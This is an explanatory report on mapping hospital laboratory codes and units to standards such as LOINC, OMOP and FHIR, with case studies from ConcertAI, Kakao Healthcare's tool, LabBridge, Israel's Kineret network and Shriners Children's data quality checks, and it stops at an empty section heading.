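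Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours can also suppress an alert that a patient needs. When Tuttle and colleagues added this silence to their per-prediction analysis, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. In their data, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours of a stay were high enough to trigger an alert, compared with less than 3% later. Many of the early alerts were false, but 72% of sepsis cases began within the first twelve hours. If a patient triggers an alert on arrival, a nurse correctly finds no sepsis, and the patient deteriorates five hours later, the system will not send a second alert.

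A hospital could shorten the period when alerts are silenced in the emergency department, or let a sharp rise in the score trigger an alert during that period, but neither study tested these options. Staff could also filter the alerts, either by having nurses screen them, as at Kaiser Permanente, or by asking clinicians to confirm or dismiss each one, as at Johns Hopkins. Both approaches take a lot of staff time when there are 21 to 35 alerts for each case within twelve hours.

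## Translating local codes and units into standard ones

Mapping means assigning each local code or unit to its equivalent in a standard list. Even hospitals that share an EHR may need it, as Mass General Brigham found with its sepsis model. Laboratory results are often the hardest to map. Rosenau, Behrend and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data Through Iterative Refinement*, checked samples of FHIR records at 20 German university hospitals against the stricter rules of a national research portal. The hospitals coded diagnoses, procedures and medicines similarly because German billing law requires it. Laboratory results were harder to harmonise because the code and the value depend on each other. For example, a result of 5.5 can't be interpreted without knowing the test and the unit.

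### One glucose result, step by step

Suppose a hospital laboratory stores a patient's blood sugar under the label "GLU-P", with the value 5.5 and the unit "mmol/l" (millimoles per litre, the number of molecules in a given volume). To add this result to a shared database, an engineer first chooses a LOINC code.

A LOINC code combines up to six facts: the substance, the kind of quantity, the timing, the specimen, the type of scale and sometimes the method. The formal name lists them in that order, as in CISMeF's *Glucose:MCnc:Pt:Ser/Plas:Qn:*, an entry in a catalogue from Rouen University Hospital. This code is for glucose, as a mass concentration, at one point in time, in serum or plasma (the liquid part of blood), on a numerical scale and by any method. Glucose in blood has at least four common codes:

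| Specimen | Mass per volume, usually mg/dL | Moles per volume, usually mmol/L |
|---|---|---|
| Whole blood | 2339-0 | 15074-8 |
| Serum or plasma | 2345-7 | 14749-6 |

Find-A-Code's *Glucose* also lists separate codes for test strips and for fasting patients alongside the whole-blood codes. The "P" in the label probably means plasma, which would make 14749-6 the right choice, but someone has to confirm this with the laboratory. LOINC discourages codes that merge whole blood with serum and plasma, partly because whole-blood tests usually take place at the bedside and serum or plasma tests in a laboratory.

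Next, the engineer has to write the unit in a form that a computer can read. Kesselmeier, Thalheim and colleagues (2026), in *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*, studied medication risks in nearly 800,000 stays at ten German university hospitals. All ten used the same FHIR specification, but it let each hospital choose how to write its units, so the same unit appeared as "mg/dL", "mg / dL" and "mg dL⁻¹". The researchers recommend the Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM), a standard notation for units. Capital letters need care because some laboratories write "G/L" for billions of cells per litre, which a program that ignored capitals would read as grams per litre.

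If the shared database holds glucose in mg/dL, the engineer then has to convert the value. This takes the molar mass of glucose, which LOINC gives as 180.156 grams per mole, or 180.156 milligrams per millimole:

5.5 mmol/L × 180.156 mg/mmol = 991 mg/L = 99 mg/dL

The last step divides by ten because a litre contains ten decilitres. The factor from mmol/L to mg/dL is about 18 for glucose, but each substance has its own factor. The code also has to change, from 14749-6 to 2345-7, because the result is now a mass concentration. If a program converted the value but kept the old code, the code would no longer match the unit.

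A plausibility check tests whether a converted value falls within a range that clinicians consider possible. Kumar, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, did this for a study of 1.86 million people with chronic kidney disease in three countries. Their sources reported creatinine in at least eight ways, including "mmol" with no volume and "microU/L", a unit of enzyme activity. The researchers chose one standard unit for each test, loaded a table of conversion factors and agreed on upper and lower limits with medical advisers. They kept the original value and unit beside the standardised ones so that anyone could check a conversion.

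Kesselmeier and colleagues sensibly suggest that each hospital assign LOINC codes and standard units itself, because this takes familiarity with the local laboratory. They suggest that a central team then decide which codes to group together and which unit to use, since those choices depend on how the data will be used. An organisation that converts a whole network to one data model has to repeat this process for every kind of record.

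### What a model sees when the unit is lost

If the unit is lost on the way to the database, a healthy patient's blood sugar of 5.5 mmol/L (99 mg/dL) reaches the model only as 5.5. A model trained on mg/dL would treat that as low enough to kill. If the same result were recorded as 99 mg/dL and lost its unit, a model trained on mmol/L would treat it as the equivalent of nearly 1,800 mg/dL.

The damage is greater when one hospital's entire glucose feed loses its units. Suppose a decision tree separates patients at 70 mg/dL. A healthy patient at 5.5 mmol/L and a patient with badly controlled diabetes at 15 mmol/L (270 mg/dL) would both fall on the low side, so the model could not distinguish them. In a model that uses a weighted sum, the difference between the two patients would be an eighteenth of its true size. Deleting the impossible values is safer, but many models replace a missing result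 with an average one, which makes the diabetic patient look ordinary.

Engineers can sometimes work out a missing unit from the values. Kumar and colleagues found haemoglobin results without units that ranged from 3 to 22, and assigned them grams per decilitre because the distribution fitted that unit. This works well for a large batch from one source. A single glucose result of 40 with no unit is much harder to interpret, because 40 mg/dL is dangerously low and 40 mmol/L (about 720 mg/dL) is dangerously high.

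### A program that repaired 6.34 billion results

Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, automated much of this work at ConcertAI, a company with a database of about 10 million American cancer patients. Their program covered 6.34 billion numerical results under 428 LOINC codes. The results already had standard codes for the test, and most had them for the unit. The program looked for mismatched pairs of test and unit codes and tried to correct them without using the original labels, which such databases often lack.

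The program relies on three lookup tables that the researchers compiled by hand:

- The range table gives each LOINC code one correct unit, a lowest and highest reasonable value, and the mean and median of the results.
- The code conversion table lists mismatched pairs of code and unit, with a better code for each. For example, a "platelet count" in femtolitres must really be the average volume of a platelet, because a femtolitre is a unit of volume.
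- The unit table contains conversion factors, synonyms, common typing errors and rules for filling in missing units.

It applies them in a fixed order:

1. If the code and unit already match the range table, leave the record alone.
2. If the unit does not suit the code, look for a better code.
3. Once the code is settled, standardise, convert or fill in the unit.
4. Accept a change only if the resulting value falls within the reasonable range for the new code.
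5. If two changes would both pass, choose the one that brings the value closer to the median.

The program corrects the code before the unit because the unit is often a clue to what the laboratory measured. If a glucose result of 5.5 mmol/L had the code for mass per volume, the program would change it to the code for moles per volume and leave the value at 5.5. The record would then be consistent, but other patients' glucose would still be in mg/dL under a different code. A sepsis model that takes a single glucose input would need a further conversion.

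The last rule deals with ambiguous units. A glucose result of 99 g/dL could be correct as written, which would make it 99,000 mg/dL, or someone could have left out the "m". The range table rules out 99,000 mg/dL, so the program changes the unit to mg/dL and keeps the 99. Each repaired record also lists what the program changed, why, and the original entry, so every change can be reversed.

The share of records with the correct unit rose from 73.1% to 99.7%, and the share with any unit rose from 92.7% to 99.8%. In the worst of three large data sources, the share with the correct unit rose from 63.3% to 99.6%. The number of codes with at least 99% of their records in the correct unit rose from 125 to 370, leaving 58 of the 428 codes below that threshold.

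### What the 99.7% measures

"Correct" here means that the unit agrees with the researchers' own range table. The researchers did not compare the repaired records with the original laboratory reports, so nobody knows how many of the repaired results are true. They checked that repaired values had a similar distribution to values known to be correct, but this is a weak test because the program accepts only changes that put a value inside the expected range. The rise to 99.7% also includes harmless relabelling. For example, platelet counts in billions per litre and thousands per microlitre are numerically identical, but only one unit counted as correct.

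Both researchers work for ConcertAI and built the tables from its data. They tested the program separately on the three large sources to show that it would work elsewhere, but all three contribute to the same database. The paper calls these sources subsets, although together they hold about 8.5 billion records, more than the 6.34 billion in the whole database. The sources must overlap, or the researchers must have counted their records differently. A hospital system with different laboratories and different recurring errors should expect to do its own testing.

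The ranges can also leave out real results from the sickest patients. The researchers set them at or near the extremes of their data, after leaving out roughly the top and bottom 0.5%. The range for glucose is 40 to 400 mg/dL, but people with diabetic emergencies can go well above 400. Platelets have an upper limit of 800, which some patients with blood cancers exceed. The program leaves an extreme value in the database unchanged if its unit is right, but won't make the repair if the unit needs one. The researchers also suggest using the ranges to flag results for exclusion or closer review, and excluding them would remove results from some real emergencies.

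Choosing the value closer to the median can do more harm than leaving a result unrepaired. Kappa light chains are antibody fragments that doctors measure in patients with multiple myeloma, and their reasonable range is 0.1 to 5,000 mg/L. Suppose a laboratory correctly reports 2 g/L, which is 2,000 mg/L. If the unit table also allowed for "g/L" being "mg/L" with the "m" missing, the program would have to choose between 2,000 mg/L and 2 mg/L. Both are in range, but 2 is much closer to the median, so the program would change a very high result to a low one.

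The paper's tables and text contain mistakes. One table gives glucose the code 26515-7, which CISMeF lists as the platelet count (*Platelets:NCnc:Pt:Bld:Qn:*). The text gives glucose in blood the code 1920-8, which is not among Find-A-Code's glucose codes. Another table has the right code, 2339-0, which matches LOINC's *Glucose [Mass/volume] in Blood*. The paper also gives the factor for converting g/L to mg/dL as 1, but it should be 100, because a gram is 1,000 milligrams and a litre is ten decilitres. With a factor of 1, a normal glucose of 0.99 g/L would become 0.99 mg/dL, and the range check would block the change. The check might not block the same error in a test with a wider range.

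These may be misprints that do not affect the working program. ConcertAI has released its source code with tables for 146 tests, and anyone using the tables should look up each code in the LOINC database and recalculate each factor from the units. The researchers say the program is for research data and not for bedside decisions, which is a reasonable limit given how it guesses.

### Language models that suggest a code

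ConcertAI's program starts with records that already have a LOINC code, so someone still has to match local codes such as "GLU-P" to LOINC codes first. Language models can now suggest a match for a person to approve.

In *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested software that maps local terms for diagnoses and surgical procedures to SNOMED CT at nine university hospitals in four South Korean networks. Kakao Healthcare, which built the software, has used it on 189,455 terms. Staff first expand abbreviations by hand, because "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis in neurology and mitral stenosis in cardiology. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then translates any Korean terms into English. The software looks for an identical term in SNOMED CT or in mappings that people have already approved. If it finds none, it converts the term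 into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for SNOMED CT terms with similar numbers. A person reviews the suggestions and can create a new concept if none fits.

The researchers compared the suggestions with mappings that terminology experts and doctors had made by hand. In this test, the software could also use approved mappings from the other three networks.

| | Ewha | Korea University | DongSan | Kyung Hee |
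|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses: identical term found | 94.5% | 36.6% | 94.9% | 55.2% |
| Diagnoses: first suggestion correct | 97.4% | 73.2% | 97.2% | 81.4% |
| Diagnoses: correct code in top five | 98.7% | 89.7% | 98.5% | 92.8% |
| Surgery: identical term found | 97.6% | 29.8% | 96.9% | 28.3% |
| Surgery: first suggestion correct | 98.5% | 66.1% | 97.9% | 65.1% |
| Surgery: correct code in top five | 99.2% | 82.6% | 98.7% | 84.7% |

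Park and colleagues report overall top-five accuracies of 92.6% for diagnoses and 93.6% for surgical procedures, but these do not match the results for the separate networks. Averaging those results, weighted by each network's number of codes, gives about 94% for diagnoses and 89% for procedures.

The language model explains little of the large differences between networks. Without the other networks' mappings, top-five accuracy for diagnoses was between 85.5% and 88.9% at every network. With them, Ewha and DongSan scored much higher than the rest, probably because they share an EHR and so use the same wording, which let the software copy most of the answers. A health system whose hospitals share an EHR may therefore need to map each term only once, but a wrong mapping at one hospital will spread to the others.

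The average time to map a term fell from 10 minutes to 2.4. At those rates, mapping all 189,455 terms would take about 7,600 hours instead of about 31,600. People still had to map 70% of terms manually, with the software's suggestions in front of them. The times come from one six-person team's records, and the paper does not compare them with those of a similar team working without the tool over the same period.

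*Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes LabBridge, a system that matches laboratory tests to LOINC codes. LabBridge translates the test name into English if necessary, retrieves likely codes and background information, and asks a language model to choose a code. The model answers five times, and the system uses the most common answer. The software then checks that the code exists. If it does not, the model tries again, up to five times, before the case goes to an expert.

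The researchers tested LabBridge on 317 test names from a hospital in Guangdong, China, and 288 from MIMIC, a public research database of patients at a hospital in Boston. Accuracy was between 81% and 90%, depending on the language model, when the models chose from a shortlist of 1,487 common codes. When the best model had to choose from all 104,054 codes in LOINC, its accuracy fell to 41% on the Chinese names and 39% on the English ones. Without the retrieval step, the models had to recall codes from memory, and none got more than 36% right.

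People also find this task difficult. The two clinical graduate students who prepared the answers agreed on only 63.4% of them. They disagreed mostly over fine distinctions, such as serum or plasma, and one senior physician settled their disagreements. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that 90% accuracy therefore means agreement with that physician's judgement, not that the system performs better than a person.

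A result also has to go into the right field of the record. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data* (Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa, 2026) tested how well two models could place 65 columns from MIMIC in FHIR. With full descriptions of the tables, GPT-4o averaged 80.6% with its best prompting method and Meta's Llama 3.3 averaged 69.5%. These figures are generous because each model could offer three suggestions and needed only one to be correct. In most errors, the model found the right part of FHIR but picked the wrong field, such as the end of a period instead of the start.

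When the researchers removed the table names and descriptions and shuffled the columns, finding the right FHIR resource became the main problem. Searching column by column put the right resource among the top five candidates only half the time. Grouping related columns first raised this to 94%, and GPT-4o's accuracy in choosing the field rose from 54.9% to 76.8%. Old hospital databases are often poorly documented, so these results may be closer to what a health system would get.

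The best models in all three studies date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. However, Wu and colleagues note that the models may have seen MIMIC's documentation during training. The FHIR study has the same weakness, since its answer key came from a published conversion of MIMIC. A better model would also not supply missing information. If a label does not show whether the sample was plasma or whole blood, someone has to ask the laboratory.

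### What the reviewer has to check

A reviewer who sees only the local label and the suggested code can judge little more than whether the words look alike. For a laboratory test, they also need the specimen, timing, method, unit and a sample of real values from that hospital. The following mistakes would all pass a check that the code or field exists. The fasting glucose and arrival time errors are hypothetical.

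| Local item | Wrong mapping | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose at any time of day | Fasting glucose | The doctor's order or the time of the sample |
| Average platelet volume | Platelet count | A unit of femtolitres |
| Mucus threads in urine | Protein in urine | The original Chinese label |
| Arrival in intensive care | Start of the hospital stay | The patient's admission time |

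The urine error occurred when LabBridge's translation software turned the Chinese for "mucus threads" into "mucilaginous proteinuria". Its automatic check did not catch the mistake because protein in urine has a valid LOINC code. The glucose error would be even harder to spot, because fasting and non-fasting tests use the same unit and have similar ranges. A reading of 7.5 mmol/L is unremarkable after lunch but suggests diabetes in someone who has fasted.

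The reviewer must also be free to reject every suggestion. Kakao's software has no option to mark a term as having no equivalent, so it suggests candidates even when none is correct. Experts found no valid SNOMED CT concept for 219 surgical terms at Korea University's hospitals.

Starting with the most common tests makes sense. Accuracy figures for laboratory and diagnosis tools are per name, but one wrong mapping for potassium would affect far more patients than one for a rare hormone. LabBridge was also less accurate on the most common Chinese names (85%) than on the least common (93%), because routine tests have more codes that are nearly the same.

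Wu and colleagues argue that confirming a suggestion is much faster than searching for a code. That is probably true, but confirming suggestions also encourages automation bias, especially after several hundred correct ones in a row. None of the three studies measured how often reviewers approved a wrong suggestion. A health system could measure this by adding known errors to the queue, or by having a second person map a sample of terms without seeing the suggestions.

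A missing mapping is easier to find than a wrong one. When a test has no standard code, the count of unmapped terms goes up, and a researcher who searches for glucose finds no results from that hospital. A wrong mapping produces a valid code and a believable number, so it would improve a data quality score based on completeness. Kesselmeier and colleagues found that errors in codes and units ranged from challenging to impossible to detect, especially when analysts could not see individual patients' records.

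Comparing hospitals after mapping can expose some of these errors. If the median glucose is 100 mg/dL at five hospitals and 5.5 at the sixth, the sixth hospital's results were not converted from mmol/L. The comparison would not reveal a mix-up between plasma and whole blood, because their values are too close. When a reviewer finds a wrong mapping, the hospital can correct past results only if it has kept the original label, value and unit. It also needs to know which models used the faulty data, because their alert thresholds may have been set on it.

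## Converting an Israeli hospital network to one data model

Israel's Ministry of Health is doing this kind of mapping for whole hospitals at once through its Kineret programme, which copies their records into OMOP so that researchers can run one query on all of them. The ministry owns 25 institutions: 11 general hospitals, 9 mental health centres and 5 geriatric centres. Rappoport, Livne and colleagues (2025) report in *Kineret* that six had joined by 2025 and a seventh was close to joining. EMA's *Kineret* (2024), the network's entry in a European Medicines Agency catalogue, listed seven by December 2025.

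The first six hospitals, all general hospitals, joined fairly quickly. A conference poster, *Large variety Country size RWD data-lake* (2023), shows that their data were in OMOP by October 2023. That was either two or four years after the launch, since Rappoport and colleagues give both 2021 and 2019 as the launch date. The seventh hospital took about two more years.

### Eleven hospitals and two vendors

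Each hospital ran its own installation of NAMER, an EHR built on software from the German company SAP. Over about four years, the hospitals have switched to Chameleon, from the Israeli company Elad. Some data are also in separate laboratory systems and in MAX, an EHR developed for one site. Kineret's engineers could reuse most of their extraction code across hospitals, but had to adapt it wherever a site had its own system.

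NAMER was itself an attempt at standardisation. According to a research paper for Israel's parliament, the Knesset (2010), all of NAMER's parts were due to be running in the 11 general hospitals by December 2003. Seven years later, ten hospitals ran the administrative part, but only five fully used the part for managing wards. Sheba, the country's largest hospital, used only the laboratory part, and Rambam in Haifa had a different product for radiology and operating rooms. The project had cost about 257 million shekels by the end of 2009.

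Neither Sheba nor Rambam is among the first six hospitals in Kineret. Rappoport and colleagues do not explain why hospitals joined in the order they did. If the hospitals with the most unusual systems join last, each remaining conversion will probably take more work than the early ones did.

The codes also varied. The ministry's own diagnosis catalogue extends an older American edition of ICD with local entries, and each hospital may add more. Some codes and descriptions are in Hebrew. Many medicines have Israeli brand names that no international code system includes.

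### From the hospital to the cloud

Engineers call this kind of conversion "extract, transform, load" because they copy data out of the source, reshape it and put it into a new database. Kineret's team first profiled the data to learn what each source contained. Coders and experts in clinical notes then specified how to convert it, and engineers wrote the programs.

Data are extracted and de-identified inside each hospital. A program replaces the patient's identity number with a code and deletes phone numbers, addresses and other identifying details. The hospital then sends the data over an encrypted connection to Amazon's cloud, where each site has its own area. The cloud therefore never holds patients' identity numbers, but Israel's rules on health data still had to be adapted to allow cloud storage. The directorate that runs the hospitals approved the cloud design and the anonymisation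 process in April 2024.

The transformation happens in the cloud. Once a potassium result has its standard codes, for example, the program puts it in OMOP's measurement table and links it to the right patient and visit.

Throughout the conversion, the team runs standard quality checks from Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), the research network behind OMOP. It also compares the amount of data before and after conversion to catch dropped or duplicated records. Rappoport and colleagues do not publish the results of these tests, so outsiders cannot tell how the six hospitals compare.

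The last step loads each hospital's data into a separate database, so Kineret is a set of databases that share one data model. A single copy of ATLAS, a query tool from OHDSI, connects to all of them, so a researcher can define a group of patients once and count them at every hospital. Together the databases hold about 1.36 billion measurements, 98 million drug records, 70 million diagnoses and 52 million visits, more than half of them outpatient.

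At first, researchers could see only their own hospital's data. All the hospitals agreed to give them access to data from across the network after about a year and a half of joint work. Each hospital had its own concerns, and the programme set up one forum for financial rules and another for research. Every hospital had representatives on both. Without that agreement, a common data model would have been of little use for comparing hospitals.

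### Linking a patient across hospitals

Many people attend more than one hospital. Someone might be treated for a heart attack at Hillel Yaffe, on the coast, and arrive at Shamir, near Tel Aviv, with heart failure a year later. If the two records have unrelated identifiers, a researcher will see two patients, one who never came back after the heart attack and one with no medical history.

Kineret can link a patient's data from the two hospitals because every Israeli has a government identity number, which hospitals record. The de-identification program turns this number into a code using a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but is hard to reverse. Both hospitals should therefore produce the same code for the same person. Researchers never see the identity number, whereas the San Francisco team had to match patients by social security number.

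Hashing alone would be weak protection because an Israeli identity number has only nine digits. Anyone who knew the function could hash every possible number in minutes and look up a particular patient. The usual defence is to mix a secret into the number before hashing it, but every hospital then has to use the same secret or the codes will not match. Rappoport and colleagues do not describe how Kineret handles this. They report that each update replaces all the identifiers, which they call generated keys, so a leaked key would not match data from later updates.

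The databases contain about 6.8 million people, a large number for six hospitals in a country of roughly 10 million. This is partly because the records go back about 15 years. The figure may also be a sum of the separate databases, which would count a patient of two hospitals twice.

Identity numbers also help the network record deaths. Its hospitals receive death records from Israel's population registry, so the database includes deaths that happened at home. Government records supplied 78% of the roughly 603,000 recorded deaths, and hospital discharge summaries supplied only 14%. A study that used only the discharge summaries would have counted most of the patients who died as still alive.

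### From 64,000 codes to 33,000

The team had to map more than 64,000 source concepts, which are the entries in the hospitals' lists of diagnoses, drugs, tests, wards and so on. It used ready-made mapping tables where a list followed an international code system. For the rest, a language-based model compared local codes and descriptions with OMOP's standard concepts. Rappoport and colleagues report that this automated approach had an accuracy above 0.9 for about 85% of terms. Specialists mapped the other 15%, or nearly 10,000 terms, by hand. Laboratory staff mapped the laboratory terms, pharmacists the medicines, and physicians the diagnoses and procedures.

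The phrase "accuracy above 0.9" is ambiguous. If experts measured it on a sample, up to about 5,500 of the roughly 55,000 automatic mappings could be wrong. If it was the model's own score for how well two terms matched, the true error rate is unknown. Each hospital has only 13 or 14 unmapped codes out of roughly 55,000, but a code counts as mapped even if the match is wrong.

The 64,000 source concepts became about 33,000 standard ones. These are some of the larger lists, along with two short ones that matter for laboratory results:

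| Local list | Source codes | Standard concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses (NAMER) | 17,207 | 10,361 |
| Procedures (NAMER) | 11,725 | 6,746 |
| Drugs (NAMER) | 6,734 | 4,410 |
| Drugs (Chameleon) | 3,661 | 2,766 |
| Laboratory tests (NAMER) | 6,633 | 3,307 |
| Laboratory specimens (NAMER) | 360 | 60 |
| Units of measurement | 232 | 109 |
| Departments (NAMER) | 1,852 | 164 |

Some of this reduction comes from merging duplicates, such as two local codes for the same drug. The two drug lists also reflect a change of vendor. A patient who has taken the same tablet for ten years may have it recorded under a NAMER code at first and a Chameleon code later, and the mapping should link both to the same standard concept. The true number of standard concepts is probably below 33,000, because that figure matches the sum of the totals for all 53 lists, which would count a drug twice if it appears in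 both systems. A few lists grew. The 615 Chameleon codes for intravenous feeding became 632 standard concepts, presumably because some local codes combined several things.

The hospitals share most of their codes, so much of this work had to be done only once for the whole network. The work continues, though, because new local codes appear in every update.

### What happens to 1,852 departments

The list of departments shrank the most, from 1,852 local codes to 164 standard ones, or about eleven to one. A researcher comparing intensive care at six hospitals can search for one standard concept without knowing each hospital's Hebrew names for its units or which codes it has retired.

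Local codes can carry information that the standard ones lack. Suppose a hospital has two internal medicine wards, A and B, and B takes most of the patients who need help with breathing. If both are coded as "internal medicine", the average oxygen level across them will describe neither ward well. Merging the codes would be worse for a model that forecasts free beds, because a manager has to know which ward will have the bed. A standard code could also hide a temporary ward that opened for an epidemic and closed a few months later.

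The detail may still be in the database. Kineret's OMOP table of care sites has 1,263 rows, far more than 164, so it probably lists many departments separately and assigns each to a broader category. If so, a researcher could look up the individual wards, but would again need someone from the hospital to explain them. The 2023 poster recommends involving local clinicians in any study for much the same reason, and warns that the quality and completeness of the data vary by hospital and department. For example, if staff began recording blood pressure more often when Chameleon arrived, the common format would make the periods before and after look more alike than they are.

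### Rebuilding everything every three months

Kineret rebuilds its whole OMOP database each quarter, partly because hospital staff alter old records, sometimes months later. Data warehouses commonly use incremental updates instead, which add only the records that are new or changed since the last update. For example, a clerk may register an unconscious woman in an emergency department under a temporary number. When staff learn who she is, they move every result, drug and diagnosis from that visit to her own record. An incremental update that selects records by recent date would miss the change, because the results keep their original dates.

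Software faults can also leave errors in old records. VINnews' *Software glitch causes Israeli hospitals to mix up drug prescriptions* (2024) describes a Chameleon malfunction that put incorrect lists of regular medicines into some inpatients' records. It affected 20 hospitals, which the article does not name. If a hospital later corrects such a list, a full rebuild will pick up the correction, but an incremental update will do so only if the EHR marks the record as changed.

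Another reason is that mappings change. OHDSI regularly revises its standard vocabularies, and Kineret's own specialists add and correct codes. If a pharmacist corrects a drug's mapping in March, a full rebuild applies the correction to every past prescription. An incremental update would leave the old code on those prescriptions, so doctors would appear to have switched drugs in March.

The third reason is privacy, since each rebuild generates new patient keys. This alone rules out a simple incremental update, because a patient's new records would have a different key from the old ones. The network must also use the same new keys at every hospital, or a patient's records from different hospitals will no longer link.

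Researchers cannot use the database during a full rebuild, and the same query can give a different answer afterwards because old records have changed. A team that wants to reproduce its results needs to keep the extract it used. Rappoport and colleagues mention the computing burden, which will grow with the data, but give no running times or costs.

Data refreshes may also run late. EMA's *Shamir Governmental Medical Center, part of Nationwide network (Kineret)* (2024) and *Hillel Yaffe* (2024) both list a quarterly refresh, but the Hillel Yaffe entry, updated in October 2024, gave March 2023 as the date of the last one. Perhaps nobody had updated that date, but a researcher would want to check.

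### A research copy and a live feed

Kineret is designed for research on past patients. In *Does the “Obesity Paradox” Have an Expiration Date?*, for example, researchers used it to study people admitted to Shamir between 2010 and 2020. Others have used it to predict how long operations will take. A researcher inside the network can first use ATLAS to check whether there are enough suitable patients, then apply to one hospital for ethical approval. The other hospitals can ratify that approval through a faster process. Approved researchers work on a cloud virtual machine that contains only the data they need.

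The 2023 poster estimates that a study can be carried out in under three months. Rappoport and colleagues, several of whom work for the directorate, also report that the programme has greatly reduced delays, but they do not compare waiting times before and after. The claim is plausible because researchers no longer have to wait for a hospital's IT staff.

Some information is still missing. Free-text notes are in Hebrew and need de-identification before use, and in 2025 the tools to analyse them were still only planned. OMOP also has no place for scans, heart tracings or fetal monitor signals. Kineret extracts these separately for each approved study, links them to the right patient and deletes them when the study ends.

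The Israeli Ministry of Health also wanted the data for validating models locally. Its *LYNX.MD בע"מ*, a procurement notice for a contract that began in 2021, describes testing a model on a large new dataset as a critical step before using it in daily practice. The contract was for a platform on which outside researchers could test their models without seeing the raw records. The supplier charged nothing for the product or its maintenance, and the ministry could buy up to 550,000 shekels of professional services a year. That sum is at most a small part of Kineret's cost, because it excludes the work of converting the hospitals' data.

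When a test produces a surprising result, somebody has to check the original charts. Ramey, Takasuka and Capra (2025), in *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions*, note that researchers often cannot trace de-identified records back to patients. According to Shamir's catalogue entry, it is possible to verify data against the source and even to contact patients, so the hospital must have some way to link the research copy to the original records. The entry does not explain how it does this with keys that change every quarter.

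A database like Kineret cannot run a bedside alert. Kineret's newest record may be three months old, while Epic's sepsis model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. Even with faster updates, a nurse could not tell from an alert based on de-identified data which patient to see. A live model needs current, identifiable data, either from inside the EHR or through an interface such as FHIR.

Israel is building that kind of exchange separately. FHIR IL Community's *תכנית הסרטיפיקציה לניוד מידע* (2024), a presentation on a certification programme for moving health data, describes a plan to give care teams and patients easy access to all the relevant information. The plan relies on FHIR and on a proposed law about who may see the data, which parliament was about to start debating in June 2024.

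A model validated on a hospital's OMOP copy might not work as well on a live FHIR feed. Engineers would have to reproduce Kineret's choice of code and unit for every input. The research copy also contains later corrections. If a doctor adds a diagnosis two days after a patient arrives, and the record gives the arrival date as its start, a model tested on the copy will receive the diagnosis as if it had been available on arrival. In live use, the model would not have it until the doctor entered it. A silent trial on the live feed would reveal these differences.

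## Measuring data quality at Shriners Children's

Shriners Children's, a system of more than 22 paediatric hospitals in North America, has published the kind of data quality results that Kineret has not. In *An AI Implementation Science Study to Improve Trustworthy Data*, Marteau, Hornback and colleagues (2025) describe upgrading the system's research database, measuring its quality before and after, and testing whether standard codes made a model more accurate.

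The hospitals treat burns, orthopaedic problems and conditions of the face and skull, among other things. Their records come from two EHRs, Cerner and the newer Epic, and a conversion program copies both into one OMOP database. Shriners built the database around 2015 and added some tables of its own, including one for patients' reports of their health.

### What an automated check tests

OHDSI supplies a tool called the Data Quality Dashboard, which runs a long list of tests on a database. Each test counts the rows that break a rule and fails if their share exceeds a set limit. The tests fall into three groups:

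- Conformance tests check that the data follow the rules of the common data model. For example, a row in the procedure table must have a code for a procedure.
- Completeness tests look for missing entries, such as laboratory results without a unit.
- Plausibility tests look for values that are hard to believe, such as a discharge date before the admission date.

These tests can miss a false record, just as they can miss a wrong mapping. If a surgeon operates on a child's left ear and someone enters the code for the right ear, the row will pass every test. The overall pass rate also counts tests rather than records, so a test of an unused column has the same weight as a test of every diagnosis in the database.

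### The upgrade to a newer OMOP

Shriners' database still followed OMOP versions 5.1 and 5.2, which made it harder to join studies with other hospitals or use their software. Marteau and colleagues matched its tables and columns to version 5.4. They also had to adapt the dashboard because it needs a version of Java that does not work in Shriners' secure cloud environment. They rewrote its database query generator in Python and confirmed that it produced the same queries and results as the original.

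After the upgrade, the overall pass rate rose from 84.78% to 88.88%, and the pass rate for conformance tests from 80.73% to 88.09%. The dashboard also ran more tests after the upgrade, so some of the gain could come from new tests that were easy to pass. The researchers report 1,798 tests in all, so a pass rate of 88.88% means about 200 failed.

One cause of the remaining failures was entries in the wrong table, such as an observation in the procedure table. In OMOP, an entry's standard code determines which table it belongs in. Suppose a hospital lists hearing tests as procedures but OMOP classes them as measurements. A conversion program that copies the hospital's whole procedure list into the procedure table will misplace the tests, and a researcher who looks for them among the measurements will find none. Renaming tables and columns for a new version does not move these entries, so someone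 has to find the rule in the conversion program that misplaced them.

Version 5.4 also has fields that the older versions lacked, and some stayed blank because the old database had no data for them.

Pass rates are hard to compare between organisations. EHDEN, a European network of OMOP databases, improved its scores by more than Shriners did, but its members ran an average of 881 tests each, fewer than half as many as Shriners. Marteau and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead anyone who does not know the local circumstances. Both organisations had the most problems with conformance.

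### Missing data and the mix of records

The researchers also compared the hospitals by calculating, for each column, the share of entries that were neither blank nor zero. They found slight differences between sites. Counting zeros as missing makes sense for columns of codes, because OMOP uses 0 for anything without a standard equivalent, but it makes less sense for values, where 0 can be a real answer. For example, a hospital whose patients had little pain would seem to have worse data because its pain scores of 0 would count as missing.

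The differences suggest that the gaps are not random. Missing data are informative when the gaps reveal something about the patient or the hospital. For example, a missing lactate result often means that no doctor was worried enough to order the test, and a model can learn to treat the gap as a good sign. If one hospital's laboratory never sends its lactate results to the database, the model will treat the gap as a good sign even for that hospital's sickest patients. An average for the whole system can hide this problem. If all 22 hospitals were the same size, completeness would be about 91% whether every hospital lacked 9% of its results or two hospitals lacked all of them.

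Observations, such as vital signs, were the most common data type at every site and clinical notes the least common, but the proportions also differed, probably because the hospitals have different specialties. No mapping could or should remove that kind of difference. Marteau and colleagues suggest several reasons for the small number of notes: the conversion may leave some out, one note can summarise many observations, and staff may enter several billing codes for one procedure. Those extra codes could mislead a model that counts each procedure code as a separate operation.

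### One operation under two codes

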